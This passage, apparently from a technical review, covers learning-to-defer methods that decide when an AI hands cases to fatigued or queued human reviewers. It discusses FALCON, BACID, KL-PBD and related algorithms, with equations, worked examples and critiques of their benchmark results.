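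EDA-L2D would then make two mistakes. The first is to misjudge the expert's current accuracy. Suppose the earlier radiologist's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% over a morning of 60 exams, and the exams cause the fall. If the AI takes half of them, the radiologist's accuracy at noon is 85.5%. A rejector with one head per step, trained on full mornings, would still assume 81%. It would therefore give the AI a noon exam on which the AI has an 83% chance of being right, although the radiologist would do better. In the recurrent version, feedback could correct this estimate. The second mistake is to ignore that each deferral lowers the radiologist's accuracy on later exams. Feedback could not correct this, because the loss has no term for the effect of one deferral on the next.

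### When the expert recovers unseen

Selective feedback creates a problem even when all drift is external. Suppose a radiologist makes several mistakes before lunch, and the system estimates that the AI is now better on every case. It stops deferring, so it receives no new evidence about the radiologist's accuracy. If that accuracy recovers after lunch, the last recorded outcome is still a mistake, and the system may send the radiologist no cases all afternoon. EDA-L2D avoids this when the recovery is part of the pattern it learned in training, as with annotator 1004, but it can miss an unexpected recovery.

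Mou and colleagues suggest occasional deferrals to gather feedback, like the exploration of Dang and colleagues. However, the shrinking exploration rate poorly suits people who tire and recover every day. With four labels and three experts, each expert receives a random case only about once in 325 rounds by round 100,000. A constant rate, or one that restarts each session, would suit such people better.

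The system does not need to explore if the expert's accuracy can only fall. An old run of successes may overstate the expert's present accuracy but never understate it, so the system will try the expert again and discover any decline. Seznec and colleagues explain that if accuracy can also rise, algorithms need random exploration, a test for changes, or a way of forgetting old results. Forgetting is the simplest of these for a designer who knows when recovery is likely, since the system can reset its estimate at those times, such as after every lunch break.

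Exploration has a cost even when each observation is free of noise. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, points out that an unused option can become the best one without any change in the rewards of the option in use. He considers a case in which one option may improve once, by a known amount, and a single trial is enough to recognise the improvement. For a choice between two options, the loss when the improvement happens is, up to constant factors and for long enough sessions,

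g√T + g²T / (r + g)

where g is the gap between the options and r is the expected loss from trials if nothing ever changes. (The total can't exceed gT, the loss from never noticing.) Spending more on trials lowers the second term but not the first.

A small invented example shows how much depends on the quality of the evidence. In a session of 200 cases, the AI is right on 85%. The expert is right on 75% of the first 100 cases and, after an unexpected recovery, on 95% of the rest. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions lost, compared with always using the better of the two:

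| Exploratory deferrals | One answer reveals the recovery | Ten answers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Every tenth case | 1.9 | 10 |
| Every fifth case | 2.4 | 6 |
| Every second case | 5.1 | 6 |

The right-hand column is more realistic. A tired expert who is still right 75% of the time is hard to tell from a fresh one, so a system that starts from even odds needs ten right answers in a row to be 90% sure that the expert has recovered. Harder test cases with known answers would reveal recovery faster, and no patient would depend on the result. If a fresh expert gets 90% of them right and a tired one 40%, three right answers in a row are enough. When the system uses real cases, it should choose those on which the AI is least sure, because deferring them to the expert loses the least accuracy.

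Evidence about other experts can sometimes replace exploration. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to past records in which every available expert forecast the same quantity. The model separates variation the experts share from variation specific to each. If two experts' forecasts usually move together, consulting one also updates the estimate for the other, in proportion to their covariance. The system then always takes the option with the lowest predicted cost. On three real datasets, it had a lower cost than eight bandit methods, and adding exploration made its results worse.

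The experts in those tests were forecasting models, and the true value became known after every round, whichever expert the system had chosen. Two radiologists on the same night shift might tire together, but one radiologist's mistakes are weak evidence of whether a colleague has just had a break. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that consulting an expert doesn't change the expert's forecasts. But when people's errors come from workload, withholding cases lets them recover. The system therefore stops observing their accuracy just as it improves, and every exploratory deferral interrupts their rest.

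## Planning a whole session with constrained reinforcement learning

EDA-L2D tracks changes in the expert's accuracy but does not account for the changes that its own deferrals cause. FALCON, which Zhang and colleagues propose in their paper on fatigue-aware deferral, does. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in many simulated sessions and learns to repeat those that led to more reward. Because the reward covers the whole session, the program can learn to give up some accuracy now to keep the expert less tired for later cases.

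### A session with limits on human use

FALCON uses the Markov decision process introduced earlier. The state consists of the current case and the expert's cumulative workload n, which starts each session at 0 and rises by one only when the expert decides a case. Each correct final decision earns a reward of 1. A simulated expert provides the human answers, and its accuracy w(n) follows the two-phase fatigue curve.

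Zhang and colleagues also want to fix the amount of human work in advance. They assign each deferral a cost of 1 and require the expected share of deferred cases, J_c, to stay between a lower limit d_l and an upper limit d_u. A Markov decision process with such limits is called a *constrained Markov decision process*, and its solution is the policy with the highest expected reward within the limits. For a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set d_l to 0.55 and d_u to 0.65. The limits apply to the average over sessions, so a policy that defers 80% of cases in one session and 40% in the next still meets them.

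The standard technique turns each limit into a price. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) traces it to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With a single upper limit d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

where J_r(π) is the expected reward of policy π. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which cannot be negative, is the price of human use. Training looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises it. When use exceeds d, raising λ lowers L, so the price goes up. When use is below d, the price falls, if necessary to zero.

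At a fixed price, the deferral rule for cumulative workload gains one term. If a is the AI's accuracy on the present case and V(n) is now the best expected total on the remaining cases after paying for deferrals, the system should defer when

w(n) − a ≥ V(n) − V(n + 1) + λ

The difference V(n) − V(n + 1) measures the harm from tiring the expert, and λ is the penalty for using up the budget. With λ = 0.10, the expert has to be better than the AI by 10 percentage points plus any harm from tiredness before the policy defers. FALCON has one multiplier for each limit, λ_u and λ_l, and the net penalty for deferring is λ_u − λ_l. If the policy defers too little, the net penalty becomes negative, which rewards the policy for deferring even cases that the AI would decide better.

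### One update of the multipliers

After each batch of simulated sessions, FALCON adjusts both prices:

λ_u ← max(0, λ_u + α · (J_c − d_u))

λ_l ← max(0, λ_l + α · (d_l − J_c))

Zhang and colleagues start the multipliers at 0.001 and set the step size α to 0.035. Suppose the limits are 0.55 and 0.65, and the policy deferred 80% of cases in the latest batch. Then

λ_u = 0.001 + 0.035 × (0.80 − 0.65) = 0.00625

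λ_l = max(0, 0.001 + 0.035 × (0.55 − 0.80)) = 0

A deferral now costs slightly more than half a percent of a correct decision. If the policy defers 79% in the next batch, λ_u rises again, to 0.01115, and it keeps rising until use drops to 65%. (In practice the steps are larger at first, because Zhang and colleagues apply the updates through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. The first one comes to about 0.035 however large the excess is.)

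The designer therefore chooses the amount of human work, and the algorithm sets the multiplier, which is the penalty weight on that work. A suitable weight is hard to guess. With the fixed weights that Nguyen, Do and Carneiro tried, coverage was either 0% or 100%. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same technique to keep a robot's average power within a budget, and the multiplier settles at a different value for each vehicle and task.

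Multipliers can overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update behaves like integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. By the time use has fallen to the limit, the multiplier has been rising for many batches and is at its highest, so use continues to fall. They damp these swings by adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change. *CSPO* (2026) adds that a large starting multiplier often leads to overly cautious policies, and a small one to long violations or to oscillation. FALCON starts with a small multiplier, which is harmless with simulated experts, but a hospital that trained the policy on live shifts would overload its radiologists until the multiplier had risen enough.

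### How the policy learns

Between multiplier updates, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is designed to learn from each batch of experience several times without changing the policy too much at once.

FALCON plays through a batch of sessions and, at every step, predicts how much reward and how much human use are still to come. It then compares these predictions with what happened. Say it expected 60 more correct decisions, deferred a case and got 62. The action's *advantage* is +2, so PPO makes deferral more likely in similar states. Human use has an advantage of its own, and with one multiplier the combined signal is

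A = A_r − λ · A_c

where A_r is the advantage in reward and A_c the advantage in use.

A single lucky session could change the policy a lot, so PPO limits the change. If the policy deferred a case with probability 0.50 and the advantage was positive, FALCON's setting removes any incentive to raise that probability above 0.60 in the current round. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

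The policy also has a memory, in the form of a *sequence layer* that keeps a running summary z of the session:

z_t = F · z_{t−1} + G · u_t

u_t describes the current case and workload, and F and G are matrices learned during training. Because this update is linear, a computer can process different stretches of a session in parallel and then join the results, which an ordinary recurrent network does not allow. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) added a reset that clears the summary when a new session begins. On a set of memory tasks, this version ran more than six times as fast as a common type of recurrent network.

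FALCON's state does not include the current step, but the memory can track it by summarizing the session. An expert who has handled 30 cases may be at step 31 or at step 99, and the value of saving that expert for later depends on how many cases remain.

FALCON's inputs do not show how tired a particular expert is. According to the paper's equations and pseudocode, the policy receives images and the workload count, but not whether the expert's answers were right. At test time it takes the highest-scoring action, with no randomness. Given the same images, it must therefore make the same choices for an expert who tires quickly as for one who never tires. These inputs only allow a plan that suits the average expert in training, although Zhang and colleagues describe FALCON as adapting to unseen experts. Mou and colleagues contrast FALCON on this point with EDA-L2D, which does receive the expert's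 past outcomes.

### The FA-L2D benchmark

Zhang and colleagues test FALCON on FA-L2D, a benchmark they built from four image datasets. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, Chaoyang has images of colon tissue in four, Flickr10K has photographs labelled with one of eight emotions, and MiceBone has microscope images of collagen fibres in three classes. The benchmark has 50 test sessions for CIFAR-100 and 20 for each of the other datasets.

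Each session has a new simulated expert, with fatigue parameters drawn at random from fixed ranges. The expert's accuracy peaks after they have handled a number of cases equal to 2.5% to 10% of the session's length, and is halfway through its decline at 25% to 50%. On CIFAR-100, that halfway point comes after 50 to 100 cases.

The four competing methods assume constant human accuracy. One-stage learning to defer uses Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, and the two-stage method follows Madras and colleagues. L2D-Pop and EA-L2D (a different method from EDA-L2D) represent an unfamiliar expert using a few example answers. Zhang and colleagues trained each method for a range of coverages and plotted its accuracy against coverage. The area under that curve, multiplied by 100, is the average accuracy over coverages from 0% to 100%.

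| Dataset | Cases per session | Expert's peak accuracy | Expert's lowest accuracy | Area, FALCON | Area, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 80–100% | 40–50% | 74.01 | 71.01 (L2D-Pop) |
| Chaoyang | 100 | 90–100% | 60–70% | 84.13 | 83.24 (one-stage) |
| Flickr10K | 100 | 80–100% | 30–40% | 64.40 | 63.26 (EA-L2D) |
| MiceBone | 100 | 90–100% | 60–70% | 86.08 | 84.61 (one-stage) |

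FALCON was ahead at every coverage on all four datasets. Its lead was 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three. Results varied by only about 0.1 points between FALCON's three training runs, so luck in training doesn't explain the difference.

On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues also tested three fatigue curves. One expert stays above 80% accuracy throughout, one tires at a normal rate, and one falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. They trained the methods on the benchmark's full range of experts for the "zero-shot" test and on the curve being tested for the "fine-tuned" test.

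| Expert | FALCON, zero-shot | Best competitor, zero-shot | FALCON, fine-tuned | Best competitor, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained performance | 79.70 | 77.25 | 79.58 | 78.78 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.20 | 71.56 | 76.93 | 73.10 |
| Rapid fatigue | 71.68 | 67.49 | 72.36 | 67.36 |

Dividing the cases between human and AI beat using either alone when the human tired at a normal or rapid rate, but not when the human's performance was sustained. Zhang and colleagues remark that the value of learning to defer is harder to see in the sustained condition.

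The FALCON paper reports an ablation, a test that removes or replaces part of a system, in which the one-stage method got the same kind of sequence layer as FALCON but kept its usual training. The one-stage method's accuracy rose at high coverage and fell at low coverage, and FALCON beat both versions of that method throughout. The paper concludes that the gain comes from combining memory with a state that includes fatigue. But FALCON also differs from the modified method in its training algorithm and how it controls coverage, so the ablation can't show which difference matters. Removing only the workload count from FALCON would directly test its contribution.

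The last experiment applies a curve from mammography to the Chaoyang images. It uses the fall in radiologists' recall from 78% to 66%, whose source is uncertain, as the accuracy of a simulated expert. FALCON again did best without retraining. The AI is probably right on 81.35% of Chaoyang images, so this expert is worse than the AI overall from the first case and helps only on images that the AI finds difficult. (The paper lists four AI accuracies for three datasets. One of them, 72.65%, is the Chaoyang figure in an earlier preprint by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, and is presumably left over from it.)

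### Where a gain at equal coverage can come from

Zhang and colleagues attribute FALCON's lead to its use of the expert's current state. Their opening illustration shows the policy sending hard cases to a fresh expert, then leaving a late hard case to the AI because the expert is exhausted. The analysis below is based on the paper's equations but does not appear in the paper. It suggests that this behaviour cannot explain the lead.

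When an expert's accuracy depends only on how many cases they have already handled, as it does for these simulated experts, the timing of a fixed number of deferrals doesn't change how many the expert gets right on average. Suppose two policies each defer 60 cases. The first defers a late case on which the AI is right half the time. The second spares the tired expert that case and instead defers an earlier one on which the AI is right 90% of the time. The expert does equally well under both policies, but the AI makes 0.4 fewer correct decisions on average under the second. At equal coverage, sparing a tired expert a hard case in this way lowers overall accuracy.

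*Better selection of the AI's errors* could account for the whole lead. For the average CIFAR-100 expert in the benchmark and an AI that is right on 65% of images, one can calculate the area that different ways of choosing cases would produce:

| How the system chooses which cases to defer | Area |
|---|---|
| At random | about 68 |
| Best competitor (measured) | 71.0 |
| FALCON (measured) | 74.0 |
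| The AI's errors first, with perfect foresight | about 79 |

The range from 68 to 79 is due entirely to which images the AI keeps, so a 3-point lead could arise without any benefit from timing. FALCON covers only about half of that range. The result for the sustained expert also suggests that the selection could improve. An AI that keeps only the images it is most confident about should raise accuracy above the expert's alone, unless the expert is almost perfect.

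Both kinds of training on the specific curves support the same conclusion. If the number of deferrals is fixed, the best plan for every fatigue curve is to defer the cases on which the AI is weakest. Knowing the curve should then help little, and fine-tuning changed FALCON's score by less than 0.8 points.

*Varying the number of deferrals between sessions* is another possible source, because the limits apply only on average. This can help while the expert is warming up. With the earlier expert, who starts at 80% accuracy and peaks at 90%, and an AI that is right on 84% of cases, deferring five cases in a session loses 0.17 correct decisions, but deferring 54 gains 2.2. Deferring 54 cases in one session out of ten and none in the others therefore gains an average of 0.22 per session, with almost the same total workload as deferring five every time.

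FALCON can do little of this. It doesn't observe the expert, so it can't send more cases to experts who tire slowly. It can respond to the images, but the test sessions are much alike. On 200 random CIFAR-100 images, the AI makes 70 errors on average, and usually between about 63 and 77. Even if uneven workloads helped, they would be unwelcome in a clinic, where they would mean idle days followed by exhausting ones.

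There are several signs of the remaining source, *weaker training of the competitors*. These methods learn from a human answer to every case, so Zhang and colleagues generated answers for whole sessions. If the simulated expert tires with each of those answers, the average CIFAR-100 expert answers about 61% of a session's cases correctly. An expert who receives only 40% of the cases answers about 82% of them correctly. The competitors would have learned from a much more tired expert than the one used in testing. Fine-tuning on the correct curve raised the one-stage method's score by 1 to 3 points, although the best choice of cases hadn't changed.

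The competitors also controlled coverage differently, using the growing penalty from the group's earlier system, CL2DC. In tests of CL2DC, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues found that too heavy a penalty markedly reduced accuracy at low coverage. Some of FALCON's lead may therefore come from controlling coverage more gently.

How the competitors were scored could matter more than all of this. Zhang and colleagues say they combined the competitors' decisions with the simulated human's predictions on the deferred cases. They don't specify whether those predictions came from an expert who tires only with deferred cases, as FALCON's does, or from one who tires with every case, deferred or not. On CIFAR-100, the second method would lower a competitor's area by 4 to 5 points, which is more than FALCON's lead. Anyone can check this in the public code.

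A simple threshold would help to separate these explanations. It would rank each session's images by the confidence of FALCON's own classifier and defer the same number of the least certain ones in every session. If this method reaches an area of 74 on CIFAR-100, planning added nothing at equal coverage.

### Limits of the simulation

A fatigue curve is most useful for deciding how many cases to defer, but comparing methods at equal coverage leaves that decision out. A designer can choose the number by finding the highest point on FALCON's accuracy-coverage curve, or by removing both limits and letting the policy set it. Either result is only as reliable as the simulated expert, because nobody has run FALCON with real people. Training takes 10 million iterations, far more than real experts could take part in, so any clinic that adopted FALCON would also depend on a simulator.

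Zhang and colleagues left recovery within a session out of the simulation to study the effect of deferrals without the complication of short rests. They list as a limitation their assumption that every case is equally tiring. Mou and colleagues note, in discussing their own simulations, that fatigue may affect accuracy differently on easy and hard cases.

These omissions remove most of the reasons to plan the timing of deferrals. Simulating recovery, or fatigue that depends on difficulty, would make reinforcement learning more useful, but the state would need more variables, such as the time since the expert's last case. For the current benchmark, a designer can find the best plan for a known fatigue curve without a neural network. A session of 100 cases has only about 5,000 combinations of step and workload, so a short program can work backwards from the last case and calculate V(n) for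 each, given calibrated estimates of the AI's accuracy.

The AI models are also weak. The CIFAR-100 classifier is a small network with 64.99% test accuracy. The classifier in the same group's CL2DC system reached 73.42%, and large pretrained models passed 90% years ago. A better classifier would not only improve the scores but also change the problem, because the expert would need to label fewer images. A classifier with 95% accuracy would make about ten errors in a session of 200 images. If the system deferred the 30 images it was least certain about, the typical simulated expert would finish the session soon after warming up, long before the steep part of the fatigue curve.

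## Deciding what to admit to a review queue

FALCON's simulated expert answers every deferred case immediately. In most workplaces deferred cases wait, so extra load causes delays before it causes errors, and the system has to decide which cases to admit to the queue. Naor solved a simple version of this problem in 1969, in which every customer brings the same reward and the same penalty for waiting. According to *Learning-Based Optimal Admission Control in a Single-Server Queuing System*, he showed that a dispatcher who knows the arrival and service rates should admit a customer whenever the queue is shorter than a fixed length. Deferred cases differ in value, since an AI's prediction may be nearly certain for one post and little better than a guess for the next. The longest queue a case should join therefore depends on how much review would help that case.

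### BACID

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024; later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*) models a social platform that sends some of its posts to human reviewers. Each post has a type k, representing the features available to the AI, and a cost c for every period it stays up. The cost is positive for a harmful post and negative for a healthy one. The AI has at most the distribution of costs within each type, while a reviewer sees the post's actual cost. A post of type k has a lifetime of ℓ_k periods, during which people view it. The AI keeps or removes each post on arrival, and that decision stands until a reviewer corrects it.

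If the AI makes the better of its two choices, the expected loss per period is

r_k = min{ E[max(c, 0)], E[max(−c, 0)] }

The first term is the harm from leaving the post up, and the second is the loss from removing a healthy one. An unreviewed post incurs a loss of r_k · ℓ_k over its lifetime. If a reviewer reaches it after d periods, and d is less than the lifetime, the loss is only r_k · d.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID, admits a post of type k when

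β · r_k · ℓ_k ≥ Q_k

where Q_k is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The weight β is 1/√(K · ℓ_max) by default, for K types and a longest lifetime of ℓ_max. Reviewers then take the oldest post of the type with the largest μ_k · Q_k, where μ_k is the speed at which they review that type. Weighting by speed makes sense because an hour spent on quick posts removes more of the backlog.

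In one simulation, posts last for 500 periods and are either borderline (average cost 0.1, standard deviation 1) or mostly healthy (average cost −1, standard deviation 1). Their values of r_k are about 0.35 and 0.08, respectively. With the default β, BACID admits a borderline post if at most five are waiting and a mostly healthy post if at most one is waiting.

The queue length penalizes the use of human time, as the Lagrange multiplier does in FALCON, but nobody has to compute or tune it.

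### Regret, and what the bounds guarantee

Theorists judge such algorithms by their *regret*, the expected extra loss compared with a benchmark that has some advantage, such as knowing all the parameters. Readers need to know which benchmark was used to interpret a regret bound.

Lykouris and Weng measure regret against a benchmark computed with the arrival rates and the reviewers' capacity known. In this benchmark, admitted posts are reviewed immediately, and the capacity limit has to hold only on average within windows of at most w periods. Even when arrivals and staffing vary over time, BACID's average regret per period is at most of the order of w · √(K · ℓ_max) + K, where ℓ_max is the maximum lifetime of a post. Lykouris and Weng also proved that every deterministic stationary policy has an average regret of at least √ℓ_max / 6 in some setting, so such policies cannot avoid regret that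 grows with the square root of the lifetime.

Their example for the two simplest policies has one new post per period, one type, and a reviewer who finishes a post in half of the periods. If the lifetime is 10,000 periods and each post's cost is +1 or −1 with equal chance, their results give:

| Policy | Average loss per period |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2,500 |
| BACID | at most about 2,700 |
| Review everything | at least about 3,300, over a long run |
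| Review nothing | 5,000 |

Sending every post to review does badly because the backlog grows by one post every two periods, so reviewers eventually reach each post only after people have stopped viewing it. BACID stops admitting posts once 51 are waiting, and reviewers reach the last of these after about 100 periods, or 1% of its lifetime.

### Fixed thresholds under fluctuating arrivals

Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm. The AI removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. A weakness of this rule is that it uses the average harm for a type of post, which doesn't show how much posts of that type vary. Review may help more when a type's average harm is clearly positive but its posts vary widely than when the average is borderline and the posts are all alike.

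Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the length of the queue. When many borderline posts arrive together, all of them join the queue and delays grow. When few arrive, reviewers sit idle even though they could be correcting mistakes on less borderline posts. In the worst case, every post on a busy day falls just outside the thresholds, and the system does no better than the AI alone.

In the simulation with two types of post, reviewers can clear 0.45 posts per period for 4,000 periods and then only 0.10 for the next 1,000, an average of 0.38. Borderline posts arrive at 0.4 per period and mostly healthy ones at 0.2. A rule that admits only borderline posts adds about 100 posts to the backlog every 5,000 periods. A rule that admits only the mostly healthy type uses only about half of the reviewers' time and leaves the borderline posts to the AI.

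Lykouris and Weng also simulated a rule that adjusts to the known arrival rates and staffing but not to the queue, and it too did much worse than BACID. It admits posts exactly as fast as reviewers can handle them, so utilization is near 100%, where waits grow sharply. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, while the other rules' regret grew roughly in proportion to the lifetime.

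### How the learning version collects labels

BACID needs r_k, which a new platform doesn't know. Only reviewed posts reveal their cost, so this is again a problem of selective feedback. The usual remedy is to be optimistic and use the highest value of r_k that the data allow. The algorithm then admits types with little data, and the reviews correct the estimate.

Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone can fail. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. Texts have a lifetime of 10,000 periods and videos 1,000, and videos start to arrive only after many texts are waiting. Under the default weight, texts keep joining until at least 35 are in the queue, while no more than eight videos ever wait, even on the most optimistic estimate. Since reviewers always turn to the longer queue, they never see a video. The AI therefore gets no data on videos and keeps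 all of them.

The learning version, OLBACID, adds a second queue that holds at most one post. A post enters it if the data don't yet show whether its type is harmful on average, meaning that the confidence interval for the average cost extends clearly below and above zero. Reviewers handle this post before any other. By the paper's formula for the interval, roughly 100 reviews would be enough to show whether videos are harmful on average. In the simulation, OLBACID did identify videos as harmful early on, while the purely optimistic version sent none of the roughly 38,000 that arrived to reviewers.

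These reviews use capacity that could have gone to posts with more at stake. Over T periods, they add a term of order K · ℓ_max / √T to the average regret, plus terms that shrink faster, so their effect on the average becomes small in a long run. For platforms with very many types, another version groups types that take about equally long to review and estimates costs from the posts' features, so a review of one type also informs the estimates for others.

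### KL-PBD

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to a language model that answers questions. It compares the algorithm with the best policy given the same queue.

At each round a question may arrive. The language model gives an answer and a confidence level j, for instance the share of 20 generated answers that agree with the one it returns. The state consists of this level and the number b of questions waiting for an expert. The system either returns the answer or defers the question, and it pays

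- c_hold per round for each question in the queue
- c_exp for each deferral
- c_e for each wrong answer it returns.

The marginal cost of deferral is now

M_t(b) = c_exp + (expected future cost with the extra question − expected future cost without it)

If h_j is the model's accuracy at level j, returning the answer has an expected cost of c_e · (1 − h_j). Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy defers exactly when this exceeds M_t(b), or equivalently when

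h_j < 1 − M_t(b) / c_e

The right-hand side is a threshold on the AI's accuracy that depends on the backlog and the round.

In the last round the marginal cost has a simple form. Suppose the expert finishes a question in any round with probability μ, so that each takes 1/μ rounds on average. A new question with b ahead of it then leaves after (b + 1)/μ rounds, and the model charges holding cost for all of them but the first. No later question can end up waiting behind it. Therefore

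M(b) = c_exp + c_hold · ((b + 1)/μ − 1)

Take c_exp = 0.1, c_hold = 0.01, μ = 0.5 and c_e = 1. With an empty queue,

M(0) = 0.1 + 0.01 × (1/0.5 − 1) = 0.11

so the system defers when the AI's accuracy is below 0.89. With ten questions waiting,

M(10) = 0.1 + 0.01 × (11/0.5 − 1) = 0.31

and the threshold drops to 0.69. The AI then keeps a question on which it has a 75% chance of being right, although the expert would certainly get it right.

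Earlier in the session the threshold is lower still, because a deferral also delays the questions that join behind it before the queue next empties. Each of them waits two rounds longer on average, which adds 0.02 to the marginal cost of the deferral. If five later questions would join behind it, the marginal cost with an empty queue rises from 0.11 to about 0.21, and the threshold falls to about 0.79. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy never uses a higher threshold than the one for an empty queue in the last round.

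### Pessimism under selective and delayed feedback

The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first, and only completed reviews show whether its answers were right. Estimating accuracy with a plain average of past reviews is risky. If the model is right 60% of the time at some level but its first three reviewed answers are correct, the estimate is 100%, so the system stops deferring questions at that level and gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate.

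KL-PBD replaces the average with a lower confidence bound, the smallest accuracy that fits the completed reviews. It then applies the best policy for that pessimistic value. For a run of 100,000 rounds, a level at which 80% of the reviewed answers were right gets the following bound:

| Completed reviews | Accuracy that KL-PBD assumes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.69, the system would defer questions at this level until it had about 450 reviews. Like Lykouris and Weng's optimism about the value of review, this pessimism about the AI favours review when evidence is scarce. But if the AI seems worse than it is, the algorithm also forecasts more deferrals and a longer queue, which raises the marginal cost of adding a question. KL-PBD can therefore also fail to defer questions that the best policy would defer, which made the proofs harder.

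With K confidence levels and T rounds, KL-PBD's total regret grows no faster than K · log(T)/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between the AI's accuracy at any level and a threshold (excluding exact ties, where either action is equally good). If the gaps can be arbitrarily small, the regret grows like √(K · T), apart from logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve much on either rate. In both cases the regret per question shrinks towards zero as T grows. BACID's bound per period doesn't shrink, but its benchmark assumes that admitted posts never wait, which no real policy can match, so this doesn't make BACID worse.

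### Question answering with Qwen models

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical examinations). Two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, answered the questions. One question arrived each round, and the queue held at most eight. An "expert" with access to the correct answers cleared a queued question with probability 0.35 per round. The penalties were 1 for an error, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 for each round a question waited.

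With these costs, the threshold never exceeds 0.69. On MedMCQA, Qwen3-4B was right on 79% of the questions for which all 20 answers agreed, so the best policy sends none of these questions to the expert, even when the queue is empty, although about one in five of the answers is wrong.

A variant with a less cautious confidence bound, KL-PBD+, had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and dataset, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. A rule that used the share of agreeing answers directly as a probability did well on the mathematics questions, where that share was informative, but had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+ on MedMCQA, where the share was only weakly related to accuracy. The version that used plain averages had the early-stopping problem described above.

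Accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert cleared every deferral before the next round. When the expert worked more slowly, KL-PBD and KL-PBD+ generally did much better than algorithms that ignored the queue. The simulations used an answer key in place of human reviewers, so they test the queue control and the learning but not human review.

### An extension to reviewers who make mistakes

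Lykouris and Weng assume that the reviewer is always right, as do Saketos and colleagues. The extension below drops that assumption. It appears in neither paper, and its numbers are invented.

Let g(b) be the reviewer's accuracy with b cases waiting. A deferral now has an expected error cost of its own, c_e · (1 − g(b)), so the system should defer when

h_j < g(b) − M(b) / c_e

Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 0.98 with an empty queue to 0.83 with ten cases waiting, whether because reviewers tire or because they choose to check less. With the costs from the last-round example:

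| Cases waiting | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Reviewer's accuracy | Threshold, fallible reviewer | Same, if the whole backlog suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.905 | 0.695 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

With ten cases waiting, the AI should keep a case even if it is right only 55% of the time on such cases. As the queue grows from empty to ten cases, delay lowers the accuracy threshold for keeping a case by 0.20, and the reviewer's errors lower it by another 0.15.

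The fourth column leaves out any harm to the cases already waiting, which depends on how load causes errors. If the reviewer's accuracy recovers as the queue shortens and no new cases arrive, there is no such harm. Reviewing eleven cases instead of ten then adds one review, done at an accuracy of 0.83 with ten others waiting, and doesn't affect the other ten. But if the reviewer sets one pace for the whole list based on its length, the extra case lowers accuracy by 0.015 on each of the ten others. The last column includes this further loss of 0.15. In earlier rounds there is harm either way, because the queue stays one case longer while new cases keep joining it.

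Reviewers' errors also corrupt the data that both algorithms learn from. Suppose the AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. A reviewer who is 98% accurate when the queue is short and 83% accurate when it is long would agree with the AI 88% of the time in the first case and 76% in the second. An algorithm that treats the reviewer's answers as correct would therefore estimate a lower accuracy for the AI when the queue is long, and would defer more cases to the queue. If the system logs the queue length at each review, a designer can estimate the AI's accuracy from reviews made when the queue was short.

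### Choosing the filter, the staff and the order of review together

Admission rules take the AI's answers as given, but a company can also shorten the queue by spending more on the AI. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a chatbot that resolves a task of type k with probability p_k · c, where c is the effort it receives, between 0 and 1. Unresolved tasks go to a human agent. If one task arrives per time slot, the agent finishes 0.4 tasks per slot and p is 0.8, a stable queue needs

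1 − 0.8c ≤ 0.4

so c has to be at least 0.75. An agent who finishes 0.5 tasks per slot would bring this down to 0.625. The rates are unknown at first, and the algorithm learns them while choosing both the effort and which queue the agent serves. Its total regret grows no faster than K√T, apart from logarithmic factors. Montanari and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, and their objective penalises tasks left over at the end, not the time that customers wait before then.

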